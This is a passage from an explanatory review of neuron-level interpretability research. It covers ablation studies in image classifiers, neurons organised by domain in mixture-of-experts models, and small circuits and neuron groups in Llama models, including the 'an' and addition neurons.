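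The routed neurons may also have less influence on the model's output than one would expect from their number. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the contributions of individual neurons to predictions on 23 short prompts. In most layers, the routed experts accounted for at most about half of the influence, and the shared expert for the rest. They caution that this result could come from a flaw in the tracing method.

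### Neurons organised by domain

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, asked whether the neurons that matter for a subject are the same from one sample of text to the next. They used six mixture-of-experts models and texts from areas such as medicine, mathematics, code and Chinese. They scored each neuron's importance for a domain as

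I = ‖w‖ · √(Σ (p·a)²)

where a is the neuron's activation, p is the weight the router gives its expert, w is the neuron's output vector, and the sum runs over all tokens in the sample. A neuron therefore scores highly if it adds large vectors to the residual stream.

The top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were selected for each sample. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Some of this overlap arises because texts from one domain go to the same experts. But even after allowing for the number of neurons selected in each expert, the overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected, so the samples also shared specific neurons within experts.

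The neurons for a domain were concentrated in certain experts, but an expert typically held neurons for several domains, in different proportions. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject.

These results do not show a local code for subjects. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the six models, 6.25% of a layer's routed neurons is about 8,200 neurons. On average, only 28–40% of the neurons selected for a domain were exclusive to it, depending on the model. A neuron could also be important for medicine because it responds to one drug name or to many unrelated things in medical texts. The comparison is between domains within mixture-of-experts models, so it does not show that routing produced this organisation. Dense models might have similar groups of neurons.

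### Giving each expert its own output

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *Mixture of Wide Experts*, which let them control more of the conditions. In a standard mixture of experts, every selected expert produces a full-length vector and the layer adds these vectors, so several experts can change the same entry. In the wide-expert design, each expert reads the whole input but writes to only one entry of the output. The final models have 768 experts for 768 entries, and 38 experts run for each token. Each expert has eight hidden neurons and combines them into a single number.

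The researchers trained two 19-layer models of each design on 10 billion tokens. For one model of each design, they had a language model describe what activates each output entry. They then tested each description on new passages and corrected the scores for descriptions general enough to fit other entries too. Higher scores mean more specific descriptions.

| Design | Total parameters | Multiply-and-add operations per token | Prediction error (loss) | Specificity score |
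|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Wide experts | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The two routed designs have the same number of experts, experts running at once and hidden neurons per expert, and the same amount of training. They differ mainly in where the experts write their outputs, although this also changes the total number of parameters. This is the best-controlled comparison of the language models discussed here, and it suggests that routing alone does not make output entries readable. The wide-expert entries scored slightly higher than the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs, at 0.489, but the wide-expert model had a higher prediction error than the standard mixture of experts.

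Mankash and colleagues scored the entries that an MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas *The Expert Strikes Back* tested hidden neurons, so the low score for the standard design does not contradict that paper. The axes of the residual stream are in principle arbitrary. The wide-expert design makes them meaningful by giving each entry its own expert, which leaves about 95% of the entries at zero for any one token. Because each entry combines eight hidden neurons, it could have a clear meaning even if none of those neurons did.

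## Removing neurons, and keeping only a few

A preferred stimulus shows what excites a neuron, but the rest of the network may make little use of that neuron. To test whether it matters, researchers ablate the neuron by setting its activation to zero or to its average, then measure where the network's performance drops. They can also ablate everything in a layer except a few neurons. In image networks, removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy but can make the network much worse at recognising particular classes. In language models, small groups of neurons account for some behaviours almost completely, even when removing any one of them has little effect.

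### Necessary and sufficient units

Suppose two units, A and B, both respond to cats, and a later unit has to indicate whether a picture shows a cat. The table gives the effect of removing A, B or both, depending on what the later unit relies on.

| What the later unit relies on | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | Works | Works | Fails |
| A and B together | Fails | Fails | Fails |
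| A only | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Other units | Works | Works | Works |

A unit is necessary if removing it causes a failure, and sufficient if it can perform the pair's function without the other unit. If the later unit needs only one of A and B, no matter which, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it needs both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. A and B have the same preferred stimulus in all four cases, so synthesised images and top examples cannot distinguish the cases.

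When either A or B is enough for detection, removing one unit at a time makes each seem to do nothing. Removing B to test whether A is sufficient can also mislead. If the later unit relies entirely on units other than A and B, detection still works without B, so A might seem sufficient. A test of sufficiency therefore also requires evidence that removing both units impairs detection.

The value that replaces the activation also matters. If a unit's activation is about 5 for every input, it carries no information about the input, but later layers may still depend on that constant. Setting the activation to zero would then do damage that setting it to its average would not. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in networks that classify small photographs, so they used zeros. This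 may be because some channels are inactive for most pictures and very active for a few, so hardly any picture produces their average activation.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They removed units one at a time from three networks, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, and measured how much the error on new images rose. They scored each unit's selectivity by its class-conditional mean selectivity for its best class.

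In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the networks for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. The ImageNet network also did not depend more on its selective units than on its other units.

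The researchers also removed growing numbers of units in random order. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues inferred that networks that generalise well depend less on single units, so they warned that activation maximisation may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result holds for other features.

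### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also recorded the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded most strongly to images of beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded most strongly to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed, lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

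These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Suppose a network has 100 classes, and removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one of them by 40 points. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.4 points. If removing a unit that responds to edges in every picture lowers accuracy on each class by 1 point, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. The edge unit looks more important, although one class depends heavily on the selective unit. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern: the more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-affected class.

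Looking only at the worst-affected class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because with 365 classes and 200 test images for each, some class will lose a few points by chance. But removing random directions from the layer instead of units did less damage to the worst-affected class.

The damage also fit the images that excited the units. For example, removing a unit that preferred wheels mainly hurt classes of objects with prominent wheels. In these examples, the preferred stimulus predicted the damage well, contrary to the warning about activation maximisation. Predictions for a whole layer were less accurate. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for each class picked the worst-affected class 38% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong in most cases.

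Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. A scene class therefore depends mostly on a small group of the layer's 256 units, rather than on a single unit or equally on all of them. When the researchers trained the network with 50% dropout in this layer, the largest drop in a class's accuracy from removing any single unit was much smaller.

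### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation tests a network that has learned to work with the unit in question. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing what training rewards. Their networks minimised

E − αs

where E is the usual classification error and s is the average class selectivity of the hidden units. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

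Without the extra term, a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a smaller network trained on another set of photographs, the researchers reduced selectivity about twentyfold, almost to zero, and accuracy fell by only 2 points.

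A network could keep the penalty low by rotating its code, so that selectivity moves from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The stronger the penalty, the lower this maximum was, so the selectivity had not all just moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the penalty there may have mainly moved class information from single units to combinations.

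These experiments are convincing evidence that image classifiers do not need hidden units that are selective for classes. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and the damage to its classification of bedrooms and waterfalls suggests that it does. The experiments also don't rule out local codes for parts and textures, since even a perfect wheel detector would have low class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

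Redundancy may also explain part of the conflict. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study in which Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues removed units both one at a time and many together. Selective units again seemed no more important than others when removed one at a time, but the results of removing many together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

### The sentiment neuron

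The best-known selective neuron in an early language model has a similar history. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported that a recurrent network trained to predict text had a neuron selective for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). Nobody had trained the network to recognise sentiment, so the neuron became a popular example of a single unit that represents an abstract property.

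Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest re-analysed the neuron in 2019 and, according to Leavitt and Morcos, found that removing it had equivocal effects on performance. That year, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos think the two findings are hard to reconcile and suspect that single-unit ablation is part of the reason.

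The neuron's selectivity shows that sentiment can be decoded from its activation alone, but not that the network uses that activation. Other units may carry the same information, and later units may be able to rely on those instead. Removing the neuron could also have little effect on average prediction error even if it were essential for choosing between "great" and "awful", because most words in a review would be the same whether or not the writer liked the product.

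### Circuits from activations or from outputs

To study what a language model relies on for a task, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that can do the task when the others are ablated. Many built circuits from sparse autoencoder features because they believed circuits of single neurons would be too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons looked for neurons in the wrong place.

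An MLP's second matrix, the down-projection, multiplies each neuron's output vector by the neuron's activation and adds up the results. Earlier work on circuits had used the entries of this sum as its "neurons". Suppose an MLP has two neurons, with output vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) and activations of 2 and 3. The output is (5, −1, 5, −1). If a behaviour depends only on the first neuron, a circuit built from activations needs one unit, while a circuit built from output entries needs all four, each of which also includes the second neuron's contribution.

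The output of a real MLP has thousands of entries, so the effect can be much larger. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the activations' privileged basis, which the outputs lack. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models. With a better method of choosing neurons, circuits of activations became about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

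### Estimating each neuron's effect

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many to remove one at a time for every sentence. Researchers instead estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the result changes with that activation. If they have a pair of sentences to compare, they multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations.

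The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and removing a neuron can be a large one. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations, but it is slow and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the network. RelP holds some of the network's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the current sentence, including the weights that attention gives to each earlier token and the factor that scales each vector during normalisation. The rest of the calculation is then almost linear, and for a linear function, activation times gradient is exact.

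The exception is the gated neuron, which multiplies a gate value g by an input value u. If g is 3 and u is 2, the product is 6. The gradient with respect to g is 2, so g gets a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to u is 3, so u gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The credits add up to 12, twice the product, so RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication. The researchers use the simplified network only to choose the neurons, and test the resulting circuits in the original network.

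### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

The main test used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" instead of "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues chose neurons with 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others. They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, and set every ablated neuron to its average. With C for the circuit, C̄ for all the other neurons, M for the whole model and ∅ for the model with every neuron ablated, their two measures are

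faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the model's full behavior on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons produce none of it. For example, suppose the model prefers the correct verb by 4 points and has no preference once every neuron is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the other neurons alone give 0.2, its completeness is 0.05. Completeness reveals redundancy. If two sets of neurons, A and B, can each produce the full behavior alone, a circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because B still produces the behavior when A is ablated.

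About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. That is less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, and the number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each token. The account is nearly complete, but only for the choice between two forms of a verb in four sentence patterns. It also covers only the MLPs' part in that choice, since the attention steps, which have to bring information from the noun to the verb's position, kept running.

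A small circuit can also contain neurons with mixed preferred stimuli. Arora and colleagues examined important neurons in a larger circuit for one of the patterns. One neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task well. Another activated most positively on the English word "it" and most negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A third responded positively to the end of English phrases such as two names joined by "and", and negatively to plural forms in German and Ukrainian. The number of neurons a task needs is therefore a poor guide to how many things each neuron responds to.

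In another task, a single neuron had a large effect. The researchers asked the chat version of Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. This could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from Austin to Texas. According to an automatic description, the neuron responded to "is" in texts about state capitals, so its preferred texts fitted its role. But the researchers studied it because it had the highest estimated effect in its group, so it is unlikely to be typical.

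### Searching ten million prompts for groups

Subject–verb agreement and state capitals are tasks that people chose in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked instead for groups of neurons that work together in ordinary text. They used Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. Their method has four steps:

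1. At the last token of each prompt, estimate every neuron's effect on the model's most probable next token, using activation times gradient, and keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they make these lists together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the linked neurons into groups, at six levels of fineness, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
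4. Test the groups on another ten million prompts.

The tests measure how far an ablation changes the model's probabilities for the next token. If p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the ablation, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and D is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token and the ablation reduces that token's probability to 50%, D is about 0.7. If the probability falls only to 82%, D is about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues used these two values as thresholds. A group has to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers:

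| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All | At least 0.7 |

The layer test checks whether the model needs the layer at all. If it doesn't, the behaviour could survive even when the group of neurons that was kept contributes nothing. In the last two tests, the researchers left a few "always on" neurons untouched. These were among the most important neurons for more than 20% of prompts, and removing them could damage the model in ways that have little to do with the behaviour being studied.

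### Six neurons that follow "an"

One group of six neurons makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Each neuron is in a different layer, between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random ones usually changed almost nothing. The researchers then kept only the six neurons and four "always on" ones, out of 86,016 in these layers. The median divergence was 0.053, so these ten neurons did nearly everything the six MLPs normally do for these predictions.

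Removing everything except the four "always on" neurons gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. This may be because other neurons in these layers push the prediction towards words that do not fit "an", and the six normally outweigh them. The group hardly mattered for a few prompts. After "to give you an", for instance, the model could still predict "example" without it, presumably because the phrase is so common that other parts of the network can complete it.

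The six neurons are highly redundant. On 100 prompts, the researchers removed the layers' other neurons, except the "always on" ones, and then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six.

| Members of the group that remain | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
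| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the most effective on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Anyone who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Similar redundancy may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing a neuron's activation had little or no effect on how a model handled the concept in the neuron's description.

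Some behaviours have several backups, but others can depend on a single neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Whether the "an" group is a local code depends partly on how "local" is defined. If all six neurons responded only to this situation, Roy and Gross could call the code local, because their definition allows copies. But the experiment does not show what else the neurons respond to. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an", so the group as a whole has a very specific function, though individual neurons could still contribute to other predictions.

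### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

In other small groups, each neuron does part of a calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months. It uses the same addition mechanism for different tasks.

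According to Shilov and colleagues, this mechanism uses 28 neurons in layer 18. The neurons represent the sum through quantities that repeat at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. A quantity with a period of 2 separates even sums from odd ones. A quantity with a period of 5 has the same value for 4, 9, 14 and 19. Together, the two identify the last digit. For example, an even sum with the same period-5 value as 4 must end in 4.

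This is a very small-scale distributed code. No neuron has to stand for 14, and each can help represent many sums. Preferred stimuli could easily mislead here, because the top examples of a neuron with a period of 5 might involve 4, 9 and 14, and a reader who did not notice the interval would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Feucht and colleagues avoided this by identifying the neurons through their role in the calculation instead of their top examples.

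Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their own estimates of importance. Among the 40 neurons with the highest estimated effects in layer 18, they found 17 of the 28 that matter for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for questions about weekdays. Their search of ordinary text also found an addition group, with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. The estimates detect real mechanisms, but they can miss a large share of a known group.

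### Prompts that no small group explains

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. That share fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single group to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% when they required twelve. Even these prompts are only partly explained, because a group accounts for the MLPs' contribution in certain layers and leaves the rest of the network intact.

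Some groups will pass by chance because the program tries many groups and combinations of layers on each prompt. To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones, so roughly 7 percentage points of the coverage depend on which neurons are grouped together. A language model's classification of the groups suggests that many have simple functions. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42% of the groups it classified, while retrieval and computation accounted for less than 4%.

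Some of the other 90% of prompts may rely on a distributed code, but a prompt can also fail the tests for other reasons. If attention or other layers produce most of the prediction, removing the tested MLPs will not change it enough for any group to pass. If neurons outside a group can replace it, the group will fail the necessity test even though it is sufficient. The method also tests neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some of the relevant neurons may act earlier, when the model processes the 2 and the 5.

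The search is also biased against neurons with several functions. At each level of fineness, the program assigns a neuron to only one group, so it can separate neurons that work together or leave a shared neuron out of a group it belongs to. Neurons in a distributed code are expected to be shared, so the method is least suited to finding the groups that would show how such a code works. Rare behaviours are also hard to find, because the program can only group neurons that appear together on several prompts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may reserve small groups for frequent tasks that need exact answers, such as grammar and closing brackets, but they acknowledge that frequent tasks are also the easiest for their method to discover.

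Groups of up to 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts, and raising the limit to 128 added only 3.6 percentage points. Raising it a little further would probably not cover most of the remaining prompts. Those prompts may depend on much larger groups, or may fail for reasons unrelated to group size. Counting how many fail the layer test would help separate these possibilities, because prompts that fail it provide no evidence about whether the MLPs' code is local or distributed.
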